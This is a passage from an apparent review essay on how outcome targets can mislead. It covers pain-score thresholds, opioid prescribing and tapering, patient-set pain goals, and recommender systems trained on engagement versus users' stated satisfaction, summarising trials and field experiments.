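The last two rows are approximate because some of the paper's counts don't quite match its percentages. Raising the threshold from 4 to 5 would avoid flagging about 1,100 people with acceptable pain, but would miss about 106 more people with unacceptable pain. Even with a threshold of 7, about two in five of the people flagged found their pain acceptable, and the rule would miss 39% of those with unacceptable pain.

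Whether these errors matter depends on what the clinic does after the flag. About 32% of patients flagged at 4 had unacceptable pain. By the H/(B + H) rule, giving all flagged patients a stronger drug is worthwhile only if the average benefit to a patient with unacceptable pain is more than twice the average harm to a patient without it. If a nurse instead asks flagged patients whether they want help, a false alarm takes a minute of conversation. Low scores are more informative than high ones, since only about 1.4% of patients below the threshold had unacceptable pain.

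The records are limited because some patients appear several times. Willems and colleagues also chose the threshold using the same data they tested it on, so it would probably do a little worse on other data. A patient who calls the pain unacceptable may want a scan or an explanation rather than more drugs, and one who calls it acceptable may have given up hope of anything better.

This clinic didn't need a threshold, because patients had also reported whether their pain was acceptable, which was more useful to know. Both answers appeared when a doctor opened the record, yet in the first five months the notes mentioned pain in only 32 of 80 sampled visits by patients with unacceptable pain. The researchers then gave the specialists short talks about the problem. In the final period the notes mentioned pain in 25 of 31 such visits, and the share of patients given pain medication rose from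 8 of 80 to 10 of 31. The samples are small and there was no comparison group, but the change is large enough to suggest that the talks helped.

### Pain scoring, drug marketing and the opioid epidemic

American doctors prescribed far more opioids as the campaign spread, and many thousands of people became addicted or died. *At a Crossroads*, a 2024 review, states that prescribing rose in response to the campaign and also describes how manufacturers misled doctors about the risk of addiction. In April 2016, Physicians for Responsible Opioid Prescribing, a group of doctors, health officials and consumer advocates, asked the Joint Commission to re-examine its pain standards because they might have contributed to the epidemic. The Commission replied that critics misunderstood what the standards required (American Hospital Association, 2016). Baker, writing for the Commission in *The Joint Commission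 Pain Standards*, said the standards were a response to a national outcry about undertreated pain and required hospitals to have policies on assessing and treating it.

The dates partly support Baker. Doctors were already prescribing more opioids for chronic pain in the early 1990s, and OxyContin, a long-acting opioid that its maker promoted heavily, went on sale in 1996, five years before the standards. The standards can't have started the rise in prescribing, though they may have added to it. Scoring also had no clear effect on prescribing at the veterans' clinic, which is evidence against a simple link between the two, but that was only one clinic.

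Portugal's government made pain the fifth vital sign in 2003. Pozza and colleagues surveyed the country's hospitals six years later, and 90% of those that replied had a place for the score on their charts. They write that there have been no reports of opioid overuse in Portugal, and attribute the American epidemic to poor choices of treatment rather than routine scoring. Hospitals that had adopted scoring were probably more likely to reply, and Portugal differs from the United States in its drug marketing, its insurance and much else. Still, its experience suggests that a country can score pain routinely without an opioid epidemic.

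A British trial also suggests that more attention to pain need not mean more opioids. Diernberger and colleagues compared cancer centres randomly assigned to use a structured pain assessment, linked to treatment advice, with centres that continued their usual care. Opioids cost £17.90 per patient in the assessment group and £25.80 in the usual-care group. Centres in the assessment group also used more nerve blocks and other alternatives to opioids. However, the researchers planned this comparison only after the trial, and cost is an imperfect guide to dose.

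In the United States, pain scoring and opioid marketing are hard to separate because drug companies used the first to promote the second. In *U.S. Military veterans and the opioid overdose crisis*, Bennett, Guarino and colleagues (2022) describe how the industry cited pain's status as the fifth vital sign as a reason to prescribe opioids widely, and targeted veterans as customers. One book for veterans returning from Iraq and Afghanistan presented opioids as something people in pain deserved. According to *The rising tide of opioid use and abuse*, the industry also funded teaching material that the Joint Commission promoted, or paid the people who wrote it.

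*Pain Medication in Chronic Low Back Pain*, a 2025 review, concludes that the campaign alone cannot explain the growth in sales of oxycodone, the drug in OxyContin. That seems right, but the steps at 4, 7 and 10 in emergency departments, and the oversedated patients in Florida, suggest that scores did influence treatment once staff took them as instructions. The campaign gave doctors a reason to act on a high score, and the companies persuaded them that opioids were a safe way to do so. None of these studies can show how much each contributed to the increase.

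### Harm from cutting back

In 2016 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issued a guideline urging doctors to be very cautious about prescribing opioids long-term or at high doses. Insurers, pharmacies and state governments turned some of its suggested dose levels into limits, and many doctors began reducing, or tapering, the doses of patients who had taken opioids for years. A lower daily dose had become a target, and like a lower pain score, it can be achieved while the patient gets worse.

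Bennett and colleagues report that some veterans who could no longer get opioids from a doctor turned to heroin or illegally bought pills. Overdose deaths among veterans rose by 53% between 2010 and 2019, even though the supply of prescribed opioids shrank in the later years. Illegally made fentanyl, which is far stronger than heroin, spread through the drug supply from 2013, so the restrictions can explain only part of the increase.

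In 2021 Alicia Agnoli and colleagues published a study of opioid tapering in 113,618 American patients who had been on stable, fairly high doses for a year. They counted a dose reduction of at least 15% as a taper. After tapering, patients had 9.3 episodes of overdose or withdrawal per 100 person-years, compared with 5.5 among patients who were not tapering. For mental health crises, such as a suicide attempt or severe depression, the rates were 7.6 and 3.3. Faster reductions were associated with higher risks.

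Doctors may cut a patient's dose because they have noticed signs of misuse or despair, and such patients would be more likely to overdose whatever the doctor did. The same research group later compared the same patients before and after tapering, and found that overdoses and crises were about one and a half times as frequent in the second year after a taper began as before it. That rules out lasting differences between patients as the explanation, but not a decline that began shortly before the taper and prompted it. The danger is plausible enough to act on, particularly for fast tapers, because cutting an opioid quickly predictably causes withdrawal.

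The lower dose undertreated some of these patients. For others, the old dose was doing more harm than good, but it was reduced too quickly. A record of falling doses doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

The CDC revised its guideline in November 2022. It removed specific dose levels from its main recommendations and warned against using the guideline as an inflexible standard. It advises doctors not to stop opioids abruptly unless the patient's life is in danger, and suggests that people who have taken them for a year or longer may tolerate reductions of 10% a month or less. In July 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration ordered new labels for opioid painkillers that emphasize the risks of long-term use more. The labels also caution doctors against suddenly stopping the drugs in physically dependent patients.

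## Clinical trials of rules for deciding when pain relief is enough

Randomized trials largely avoid the main weakness of hospital records, but few compare one stopping rule with another. Most compare drugs, or compare who decides on the next dose, so their evidence about stopping is indirect.

### Stronger drugs

A doctor who responds to a high pain score with a stronger drug assumes that it will bring more relief. Krebs, Gravely and colleagues tested this assumption in a year-long trial called SPACE, reported in *Effect of Opioid vs Nonopioid Medications on Pain-Related Function* (2018). The 240 patients came from veterans' clinics in the Minneapolis area and had chronic back pain, or arthritis pain in the hip or knee, that was still moderate or severe despite painkillers. Half received opioids, starting with drugs such as morphine, and half received non-opioids, starting with paracetamol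 or anti-inflammatories. In both groups a pharmacist kept adjusting the drugs towards the same targets, which were better scores for pain and daily function and progress on the patient's own goals.

After 12 months, pain interfered with patients' lives about equally in both groups, scoring 3.4 out of 10 on opioids and 3.3 on the other drugs. Average pain had fallen from 5.4 to 4.0 on opioids and to 3.5 on the other drugs, but the half-point gap between the groups was too small to matter much to most patients. Patients on opioids reported twice as many drug-related symptoms (1.8 against 0.9 from a list of 19), and 19% of them stopped taking the study drugs, compared with 8% in the other group.

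The result is more convincing because the patients knew what they were taking, although this would normally be a serious weakness in a trial that relies on self-report. Before the trial, they had rated the effectiveness of opioids at 7.8 out of 10 and of other drugs at 5.7, so their expectations should have made opioids look better. But most patients in the opioid group took low or moderate doses, and the trial excluded people already on long-term opioids. It was also too small to measure addiction or deaths.

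In the OPAL trial, reported in *Opioid analgesia for acute low back pain and neck pain* (2023), Jones, Day and colleagues recruited 347 people from 157 clinics and emergency departments in Sydney who had been in pain for 12 weeks or less. Everyone was meant to receive the care that guidelines recommend, plus either slow-release oxycodone, at no more than 20 mg a day, or an identical placebo for up to six weeks. At six weeks, pain averaged 2.78 out of 10 on the opioid and 2.25 on the placebo. The plausible range for that difference runs from zero to about one point in the placebo's favour, so an average benefit from the drug is very unlikely. Constipation affected 7.5% of the opioid group and 3.5% of the placebo group. *Multidisciplinary expert consensus on clinical diagnosis and therapies for low back pain* reports that the opioid group also had worse pain scores after a year, and that 20%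 of them were at risk of misusing opioids, compared with 10% of the placebo group.

Rasouli, Narouze and Shanthanna (2024), in *Opioid Analgesia for Acute Low Back Pain and Neck Pain*, agree that doctors should not routinely use opioids for such pain, but they doubt that the trial tested the drug fairly. The trial used a slow-release opioid, which guidelines advise against for acute pain. Only 58% of participants reported how much of the medicine they took, and only half of those had taken at least 80% of it. The trial's doctors also aimed for a pain score of 0 or 1, but Rasouli and colleagues argue that mild pain doesn't justify continuing an opioid. Barry, a professor at Michigan State University, points out that the trial reported averages, which leaves open whether some patients respond better to opioids than others.

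About 70% of people with acute low back pain recover within six weeks without the drug. If a doctor raises the dose until the pain has gone, the treatment will therefore often appear to work, and the patient will sincerely agree that it did. Only the placebo group shows what would have happened without the drug. Both trials undermine the assumption that a patient whose back still hurts needs something stronger, but we can't draw conclusions from them about pain after surgery.

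### Letting the patient decide

Patient-controlled analgesia lets the person in pain decide when to take each dose. The patient presses a button, and a pump delivers a small dose of an opioid into a vein. The pump then doesn't respond to further presses for a set time, called the lockout interval, which gives the dose some time to act. If each press delivers 1 mg of morphine and the lockout is six minutes, the patient can get at most about 10 mg in an hour. She chooses when to stop within that limit, and she doesn't have to rate her pain with a number or persuade a nurse that it is bad enough. If she becomes drowsy she will probably stop pressing, which is a useful safeguard as long as nobody else presses the button for her.

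*Patient controlled opioid analgesia versus non-patient controlled opioid analgesia for postoperative pain* (McNicol, Ferguson and Hudcova, 2015) pooled 49 randomised trials with 3,412 surgical patients. The comparison groups received opioids from staff as needed.

| | Patient presses the button | Staff give the doses |
|---|---|---|
| Pain over the first 24 hours (0 to 100) | 9 points lower | |
| Opioid use over the first 24 hours | 7 mg more, as intravenous morphine | |
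| Satisfied with pain relief | 81% | 61% |
| Itching | 15% | 8% |

Other side effects and the length of the hospital stay were similar. The reviewers rate this evidence as moderate to low in quality.

A difference of nine points out of 100 is close to the smallest change that surgical patients notice, but the difference in satisfaction is large. McNicol and colleagues suggest that patients may value the autonomy, or simply not having to wait. Only the first explanation would suggest that the patient's judgement is what helps. The trials change both who decides and how quickly relief comes, because a patient who depends on a nurse has to ring, wait and perhaps argue.

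Some evidence suggests that waiting accounts for part of the effect. *Acute Pain Management* notes that the pump may be no more effective than staff dosing where there are many nurses for each patient. *The Society for Pediatric Anesthesia recommendations for the use of opioids* cites another pooled analysis of adult trials, which found no advantage in pain relief over intravenous opioids given by nurses. *Oral Versus Patient-Controlled Opioids Analgesia for Total Knee and Hip Arthroplasty* (Kahlon, Dhillon and colleagues) found little or no difference in pain between the pump and oral opioids across nine trials with 726 patients.

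Patients asked for the additional 7 mg by pressing the button, so it was not unwanted overtreatment. It is less clear whether it harmed them. It probably explains the itching, but slowed breathing is rare and far more dangerous, and McNicol and colleagues say that their review has not fully established how safe the pumps are. They call for large studies that include high-risk patients, pump failures and programming errors. The method also requires patients to be alert enough to use it. *Patient-Controlled Analgesia in ICU* finds little evidence for it in intensive care except in patients recovering from surgery, who are more likely to be awake, cooperative and stable.

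### A score that includes side effects

The Florida cancer hospital's rule directed attention to pain scores while patients were becoming dangerously drowsy. Doctors in Norway, where hospital patients had also died of opioid overdoses after surgery, designed a score to detect both pain and dangerous drowsiness. It adds pain at rest and pain on movement (0 to 10 each), nausea (up to 10), alertness (up to 15) and general condition (up to 15). If the total is 10 or more, the nurse calls an anaesthetist. A score of 15 for alertness, breathing or circulation alone should bring immediate help.

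A patient with pain of 3 at rest and 5 on movement, plus 5 points for nausea, has a total of 13, so the nurse calls the anaesthetist. Under a rule based on pain at rest, the nurse would not have called. Another patient could also reach 13 with pain of 6 at rest and 7 on movement and no side effects. The second patient may need more opioid, and the first perhaps less, or a different drug. A total of 13 means that somebody should see the patient, but the anaesthetist still has to decide what to do.

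*Influence of a New "Call-Out Algorithm" for Management of Postoperative Pain* (Dybvik, Skraastad and colleagues, 2017) tested the combined score on 1,152 patients at one hospital in Kazakhstan and one in Russia. For the first eight hours after surgery, nurses decided when to call an anaesthetist using that score, pain above 4 at rest, or their own judgement.

| Who or what triggers the call | Patients | Anaesthetist's visits per 100 patients | Average stay in days |
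|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 409 | 126 | 12.7 |
| Pain score alone | 417 | 163 | 13.5 |
| Nurse's judgement | 326 | 91 | 14.2 |

Patients in the combined-score group went home a day and a half earlier than those whose nurses relied on judgement. The difference between the combined-score and pain-score groups was not statistically significant in the main analysis, but it became significant after the researchers removed patients with unusually short or long stays.

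Eight hours of scoring seems unlikely to have shortened a two-week stay by that much. The groups did not differ in mobility, complications or deaths, and Dybvik and colleagues say they don't know what caused the reduction. The randomisation may also have gone wrong in Russia, where 25.5% of patients in the judgement group were healthy apart from the reason for surgery, against 4.4% in the combined-score group. That imbalance should have favoured the judgement group, but the types of operation differed too.

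The paper doesn't compare pain scores or opioid doses between the groups, so it can't show whether the combined score led to better relief or safer doses. It does show that adding side effects to the rule need not mean more work, since anaesthetists made fewer visits under the combined score than under the pain score. They judged fewer than 5% of the calls in each group to be false alarms.

### A goal set by the patient

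A doctor can ask each patient what level of pain would be comfortable, called a personalised pain goal, and treat towards that instead of using one threshold for everybody. Dalal, Hui and colleagues (2011), in *Achievement of personalized pain goal in cancer patients*, examined the records of 465 patients at a cancer centre's supportive care clinic. The median goal was 3, whether patients arrived with mild or severe pain, and was still 3 at a follow-up visit about two weeks later. They also compared two definitions of successful treatment: a fall in pain of at least 30% or two points, and pain at or below the patient's own goal.

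| Pain at the first visit | Fell by 30% or two points | Reached the patient's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Mild (1 to 4) | 33% | 63% |
| Moderate (5 to 6) | 40% | 44% |
| Severe (7 to 10) | 60% | 27% |

The clinic's success rate was highest for severe pain under the first definition and lowest for severe pain under the second. A patient whose pain falls from 9 to 6 improves by a third but misses a goal of 3, while a patient whose pain falls from 4 to 3 meets that goal after improving by only a quarter. Among patients with severe pain who missed their goal, 46% counted as successes under the first definition. *Personalized symptom goals and response in patients with advanced cancer* (2016) reports the same reversal for every symptom it covered.

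Mercadante, Adile and colleagues found an even wider gap in *Personalized Pain Goals and Responses in Advanced Cancer Patients*, a study of 689 patients in palliative care units in Italy, Brazil and Greece. After a week of treatment, average pain had fallen from 6.0 to 3.4 and 77.5% of patients felt at least a bit better, but only 30% had reached their goal. The goals were demanding, averaging 1.3 at the start and 0.9 by the end of the week.

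Mercadante and colleagues think that patients raised their expectations once they began to improve. If so, a helper who tries to meet the patient's latest goal may never be able to stop, while one who keeps to the original goal will ignore what the patient has learned about how much relief is possible. The clinic patients' goals did not change, so this may happen mainly when treatment is intensive and works fast. Goals can also be too lenient. Patients who were in more pain at admission were more likely to set a goal above 4, perhaps because they had stopped hoping for anything better.

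In *Expert Consensus Develops Multidisciplinary Pathway for Cancer Pain Management in Italy*, several panel members argued that the personal goal should replace the percentage. The two goal studies show that which patients count as helped depends on the definition. But they don't show that patients fare better when doctors follow the goal, because neither study assigned some patients to treatment guided by a goal and others to treatment without one.

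### Teaching patients to use the scale

Another approach is to keep the standard threshold and try to improve the scores. Van Dijk, van Wijck and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of a preoperative educational film on patients' postoperative pain*, showed 194 patients a film about pain scores and pain treatment before their operations, and showed 183 others a different film. They then counted mismatches, meaning patients who scored 4 or less but wanted more opioids, or scored above 4 but did not.

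The film did not clearly reduce mismatches. For pain at rest, they were 27% less common in the group that saw it, but the plausible range runs from 53% less common to 15% more common. For pain on movement, there was almost no difference. Patients who saw the film knew more about pain treatment and gave lower pain scores. They may have been in less pain, or the film may have changed how they used the numbers, in which case a nurse who follows the threshold would give them fewer drugs for the same pain. Asking "Do you want something more for it?" is simpler than showing a film and doesn't depend on how patients use the numbers.

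### Rheumatoid arthritis and the case for two targets

In rheumatoid arthritis the immune system attacks the joints, and doctors step up immune-suppressing drugs until the disease is in remission. In 2011, American and European rheumatologists agreed on a four-part test for remission: no more than one tender joint, no more than one swollen joint, a low level of a blood marker of inflammation, and a rating of no more than 1 out of 10 when patients judge their overall condition.

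A woman can pass the first three parts and fail the fourth because she is exhausted or depressed, or has a bad back. Because she answered honestly, a doctor who follows the test strictly would overtreat her with stronger immune-suppressing drugs, which increase the risk of infection and will probably do little for her back.

In 2021 Ricardo Ferreira and colleagues examined how often this could happen, using data on 5,792 patients from 11 drug trials. About 23% met all four conditions for remission, and another 19% failed only on their own rating. Joint damage seen on X-rays did not meaningfully worsen over the following year in 81% of the first group and 78% of the second, compared with 72% of patients who still had signs of active disease. However, the ability to manage daily tasks held steady or improved in 78% of the first group but only 67% of the second, which was no better than among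 patients with active disease.

So the patients' ratings reflected a real problem, but mostly not one that more immune suppression would solve. Ferreira and colleagues propose two separate targets. Doctors would adjust immune-suppressing drugs according to the joints and the blood test, and treat pain, fatigue and low mood as a second target with its own remedies. Critics worry that doctors will neglect the second target once it no longer counts towards remission. In 2022 the rheumatologists' associations kept the patient's rating in the test and raised its limit from 1 to 2, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The 2021 analysis reused data from drug trials, so it can't show whether patients would do better under two targets.

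### The comparison nobody made

None of these trials randomly assigned some patients to treatment until their pain score fell below 4 and others to treatment until they said they had had enough. Such a trial would need an outcome that neither rule directly targets. If researchers counted unwanted doses, the rule based on what patients say they want would almost certainly do better. They could instead record whether patients can cough and walk the next morning, how they slept, and what they think of their treatment a month later.

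The trial would not have to be large. If 30% of patients can't move as they need to on the first morning under the score rule, and the other rule cuts this to 20%, about 290 patients in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is fewer than Dybvik and colleagues recruited.

Because oversedation is rare, a trial would need roughly 150,000 patient-days in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise as large as the Florida hospital's. A hospital that changes its stopping rule will therefore have to monitor its own records for such cases.

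## Recommender systems aimed at satisfaction and wellbeing

A company that runs a video app or a social media feed chooses what millions of people see next, but it can ask very few of them how they feel about it. Its software, called a recommender system, scores the available posts or videos for each user and shows the ones that score highest. Most of these systems learn from engagement, meaning what users do, such as clicking, watching and sharing. Some companies now also train them on what users say, and researchers have altered real feeds to find out whether people end up feeling better.

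### Why watch time can rise while satisfaction falls

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a user with inconsistent preferences. Her impulsive side wants the next video if it is tempting. Her deliberate side weighs the video against other uses of her time and decides whether to open the app. When the impulse is strong enough, she watches the next video regardless of what her deliberate side prefers.

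In a simplified example, a user gains 10 from the first video of the evening, after allowing for her time, and loses 1 from each further video because she would rather be doing something else. If there is a 50% chance after each video that she is tempted into watching another, she watches two on average and comes out 9 ahead. If the company finds more tempting videos and the chance rises to 90%, she watches ten on average and gains only 1. At 95% she watches twenty, loses 9, and would be better off deleting the app. Engagement can therefore rise for a long time and then collapse when she deletes it.

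Better videos would also make her watch more, so the company can't tell from a rise in watch time whether it has pleased her or tempted her. Whether she comes back the next day is somewhat better evidence, because returning depends more on deliberate choice, though habit can bring people back too.

One response is to recommend less. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) describes software that suggests places to go. Unlike an endless feed, which has no rule for when to stop, the system suggests an outing only if it is likely enough to be worth the trip, because someone who drives across town to a disappointing restaurant can't get the time back. Uğurel and Yabe tested the idea on simulated travellers.

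Another response is to ask people what they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) had Twitter users rate tweets from their own feeds, some picked by Twitter's engagement ranking and others the latest from accounts they followed. Among political tweets, 62% of those picked by the ranking expressed anger, compared with 52% of the latest ones. Users said the ranking's political tweets made them feel worse about the other political side, and they did not prefer them to the latest ones. For tweets in general, they preferred the ranking's choices only slightly.

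Milli and colleagues then re-sorted the tweets by what users said they wanted. This reduced the anger and hostility but may also have left people with more tweets from their own side. Stated preferences have faults too, since someone may ask for serious news because that is the respectable answer. But the study shows that a ranking can get clicks while choosing political material that users say they don't want.

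### Training on a few answers

Companies that want to train on satisfaction get far too few survey answers. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, by Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, describes how researchers, mostly at Google, dealt with this on a large commercial platform. The platform picks something the user recently watched or read and asks for a rating from one to five. About 2% of users respond, and the company gets roughly one rating for every several thousand interactions.

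The ratings contain information that behaviour does not. The researchers compared more than two million ratings with how much of each item the user had finished. People who finished more tended to give higher ratings, but ratings varied widely among people who had finished the same proportion. For example, somebody may watch a misleading video to the end because they keep expecting an answer.

A small additional network then predicts the missing ratings. It takes the recommender's existing compact descriptions of each user, based on what they have watched, and of each item, and estimates the probability that the user would give the item four or five stars. Because most people who respond give high ratings, the network could do fairly well by always predicting satisfaction. The researchers therefore counted each low rating several times during training and corrected the resulting probabilities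 afterwards.

Finally, the system calculates the reward for each recommendation by multiplying engagement by the predicted probability of satisfaction. Suppose a user would watch one video for ten minutes, with a 60% chance of being satisfied, and another for four minutes, with a 90% chance. The rewards are 6 and 3.6, so the first video still ranks higher, as it would on engagement alone. Christakopoulou and colleagues got better results when they also set the reward to zero for any probability below 75%. In this example, that reduces the first video's reward to 0 and leaves the second's at 3.6.

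This threshold may work badly for people who rarely give high marks. If someone gives three stars to videos she likes, the system could ignore nearly everything she watches. Applying one pain threshold to patients who use the scale differently creates the same problem. The researchers found that a description of the user and the situation, with no information about the item, predicted ratings as well as the item's features did. The network may therefore be learning largely which people tend to be satisfied, or tend to say they are.

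Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, took a different approach at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. Its app sometimes shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" below a video, and users can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of users who see it respond, so the company gets an answer for fewer than one view in 10,000.

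Li and colleagues give the recommender a small separate set of parameters that learns only from the questionnaire answers, without first filling in the missing ones. This keeps the much larger volume of click data from outweighing the answers. Training compares videos that drew better answers with videos that drew worse ones, and pushes the main ranking towards the better ones. The system keeps learning from new answers. It still has to estimate how people would feel about videos nobody has rated, but it doesn't add a separate predicted rating to a reward.

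Both teams tested their systems on live traffic against the version already in use.

| Change compared with the existing system | Google researchers, over a month | Kuaishou, seven days, two parts of the service |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied answers | +0.48% (five stars) | +0.93% and +0.53% |
| Dissatisfied answers | −1.89% (one or two stars) | −0.65% and −1.13% |
| Likes | +0.53% | +0.50% and +0.24% |
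| Watch time | Not given separately | +0.56% and +0.46% |

The changes are small, partly because both teams were improving mature systems. Christakopoulou and colleagues also changed only one of the components that propose items. In their test, dislikes fell by 1.11% and dismissals by 3.03%, although they had not trained the satisfaction network on either. These drops make it less likely that the system had only learned to raise survey scores without making users more satisfied.

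They report that "satisfied engagement" rose by 0.23% and unsatisfied engagement fell by 0.93%. This main result is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had too few real ratings and used a second prediction model to classify engagement as satisfied or unsatisfied. A system can improve on such a measure by reproducing the second model's mistakes. They suggest that one of their design choices worked better because it resembled the way they had trained this second model. The result is still believable because the real ratings moved in the same direction.

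At Kuaishou, watch time and satisfaction both rose, so the two goals did not conflict there, at least for a week. To validate the questionnaire, Li and colleagues showed that people who tapped "satisfied" also liked and watched the video more than usual. That is reassuring, but the test is odd because the questionnaire is meant to capture what behaviour does not show.

Both companies ask about single items. The woman in the example could honestly call each of her twenty videos satisfactory and still wish she had gone to bed. A better question for her would cover the whole evening, and the company would have to ask it the next day.

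### People who never answer

A system trained on questionnaires learns from the few people who answer them. Suppose 500 of a video's 1,000 viewers are satisfied with it, and 3% of the satisfied viewers and 1% of the dissatisfied viewers answer the questionnaire. The company gets 15 satisfied answers and 5 dissatisfied ones, and concludes that 75% of viewers were satisfied.

The usual remedy is to give more weight to answers from people who seldom respond. If the company knew the two response rates, it could count each satisfied answer as 33 viewers and each dissatisfied one as 100, which would bring the estimate back to half. This works when response depends on something the company can observe, such as age or how often someone uses the app. But if response depends on satisfaction itself, the company would need to know who was satisfied to work out the weights. Weighting also can't account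 for people who never answer.

The rules for when to survey users can make this worse. Kuaishou shows its questionnaire only after someone has watched seven seconds of a video or half of it. This is sensible, because an opinion formed after one second isn't very informative, but people who dislike a video often swipe it away at once and are never asked about it.

A live test avoids some of the problem, since the same kinds of people don't answer in both groups. Its results can still be misleading if the new system changes who answers. At Kuaishou, the share of questionnaires with a positive or negative answer seems to have risen by about 1.6% to 1.7%, more than the share of satisfied answers did, so the improvement could partly reflect a change in who answered.

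Researchers outside the companies can recruit people, pay them to complete surveys and assign them different feeds at random. Many participants still drop out, but the researchers can ask about people's lives as well as the videos.

### Five rankings on three platforms

The largest such experiment, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), began as a competition for researchers to design feeds that might reduce hostility between Americans of different parties. Judges helped select three entries, and the organisers added two rankings. The team tested all five during and after the 2024 presidential election.

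Participants installed a Chrome extension that changed what they saw on Facebook, X and Reddit. When someone opened a feed, the extension sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before returning them. The control group's posts also went through the server but were returned unchanged, so their feeds were just as slow. The analysis covers 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week. The researchers had assigned two in seven to the control group and one in seven to each ranking.

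"Bridging" in the names below refers to material that people on both sides of a divide may appreciate. For the first two rankings, the team measured bridging with Perspective, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text for qualities such as compassion or toxicity. Effects are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks those unlikely to be due to chance.

| Ranking | What it did | Polarisation | Experience on the platforms | Wellbeing |
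|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.003 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.013 |
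| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones a language model thought both sides would value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.003 |

Polarisation here means how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other, and how much more comfortable they are having friends from their own party. It fell by about 0.03 SD overall. On a 0-to-100 feeling thermometer, the gap between the parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees from an average of 40. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so this would undo two and a half years of growth. People also became slightly more trusting of others in general.

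Experience on the platforms got slightly worse. The paper's abstract describes this as an increase in reports of negative experiences, but the measure combines four questions about each platform. Two are about bad experiences, such as seeing something that affected the person negatively, and two are about good ones (connecting meaningfully with others and learning something useful). A lower score could mean more bad experiences, fewer good ones, or both.

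The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, offers two guesses about the cause of the declines. The designers had little chance to test the rankings on users first, and reading more news about the other side may be depressing. The paper also notes that the two rankings with the largest declines inserted posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow, which may have displaced posts they valued. One of these, Add News, also had the largest estimated effect on polarisation, so a ranking can make people less hostile while making their feed less pleasant.

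Wellbeing did not change. The survey asked how often in the past two weeks people had felt, for example, cheerful, calm or rested. The plausible range for the five rankings together is about −0.04 to +0.03 SD, so the experiment rules out all but very small average effects of these changes. It is much weaker evidence about what a reranked feed could do if people used it more, because the extension worked only on computers, where participants averaged about eight and a half active minutes a day on the three platforms, and most people mainly use social media on their phones.

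The new feeds ran until February 2025, about six months after the study began, but the last survey took place in January, when most people had used their new feed for three or four months. Only 3,739 people completed that survey, although response rates to the follow-up surveys were about the same for people with and without a new ranking.

The rankings had little effect on the time people spent on the platforms. Stray and colleagues report that use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. The paper presents these figures as covering all five rankings, but they are almost identical to its figures for the two bridging rankings alone, so they may not describe the other three. Diverse Approval, for example, reduced time on X by half a minute. Even so, the results give no reason to think a company would lose many users by adopting such a ranking.

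### Hiding toxic posts

In a separate experiment with different participants, some of the same researchers tested the simpler idea that if hostile posts upset people, hiding them should help. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) found that people whose feeds they had filtered this way felt worse.

Their browser extension gave every post and comment a toxicity score from Perspective, which predicts what share of raters would call the text rude, disrespectful or likely to make someone leave a discussion. For 60% of participants, it hid everything that scored above 0.33. Half of these people had a stricter version that also hid posts portraying others as inferior or as not belonging. The other 40% were the control group. The extension hid nothing for half of them, and for the rest it hid about as many posts as the toxicity filter did,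 chosen at random.

When a post was hidden, the posts below it moved up to fill the gap, so nothing looked missing, except that hidden comments on Facebook were replaced with "Deleted comment". The team advertised the study only as a paid chance to improve one's social media experience. They ran the experiment twice, during the 2024 election campaign and again in the summer of 2025. Of the 1,394 people who enrolled, 664 used the extension and completed the survey after six weeks.

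The filter worked as designed. Toxic material made up 7.75% of what the control group saw and 0.05% of what the filtered group saw.

Before and after the experiment, participants completed two standard questionnaires about how often they had symptoms such as worry, poor sleep or hopelessness. Compared with the control group, symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, with a plausible range of about 0.05 to 0.25. This equals 0.7 points on a 21-point anxiety scale and 1.0 point on a 27-point depression scale. The share of people above the cut-off for moderate symptoms on either scale rose by 12.1 percentage points, from about 31%.

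Both figures describe the same change, though the second sounds much worse. If many people start just below a cut-off, a one-point rise takes many of them over it. The researchers also left out the depression questionnaire's ninth question, about suicidal thoughts, and scaled up the other eight to compensate, which in effect lowered the cut-off by a point. Without that adjustment, the increase in people above the depression cut-off is only marginally significant, so the average is the safer figure to rely on.

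Hiding random posts had no such effect. People in that group had symptoms 0.08 SD lower than those whose feeds lost nothing, a difference that could easily be chance. Symptoms were 0.20 SD higher with the filter than with random hiding, so the cause was probably the kind of post removed rather than the loss of posts itself. After twelve weeks, symptoms in the filter group were still 0.13 SD higher, though fewer people answered that survey and the estimate is less precise.

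#### The researchers' explanation

Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD in the filtered group, while anger and the fear of missing out hardly changed. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter removed companionship along with hostility. A friend's furious post about a council meeting is unpleasant, but you learn from it what your friend cares about and that other people are angry too. The loneliness figure comes only from the second run, because the first run's six-week survey did not cover loneliness. Adding the first run's answers from week twelve reduces the estimate to 0.21 SD, which is still unlikely to be due to chance.

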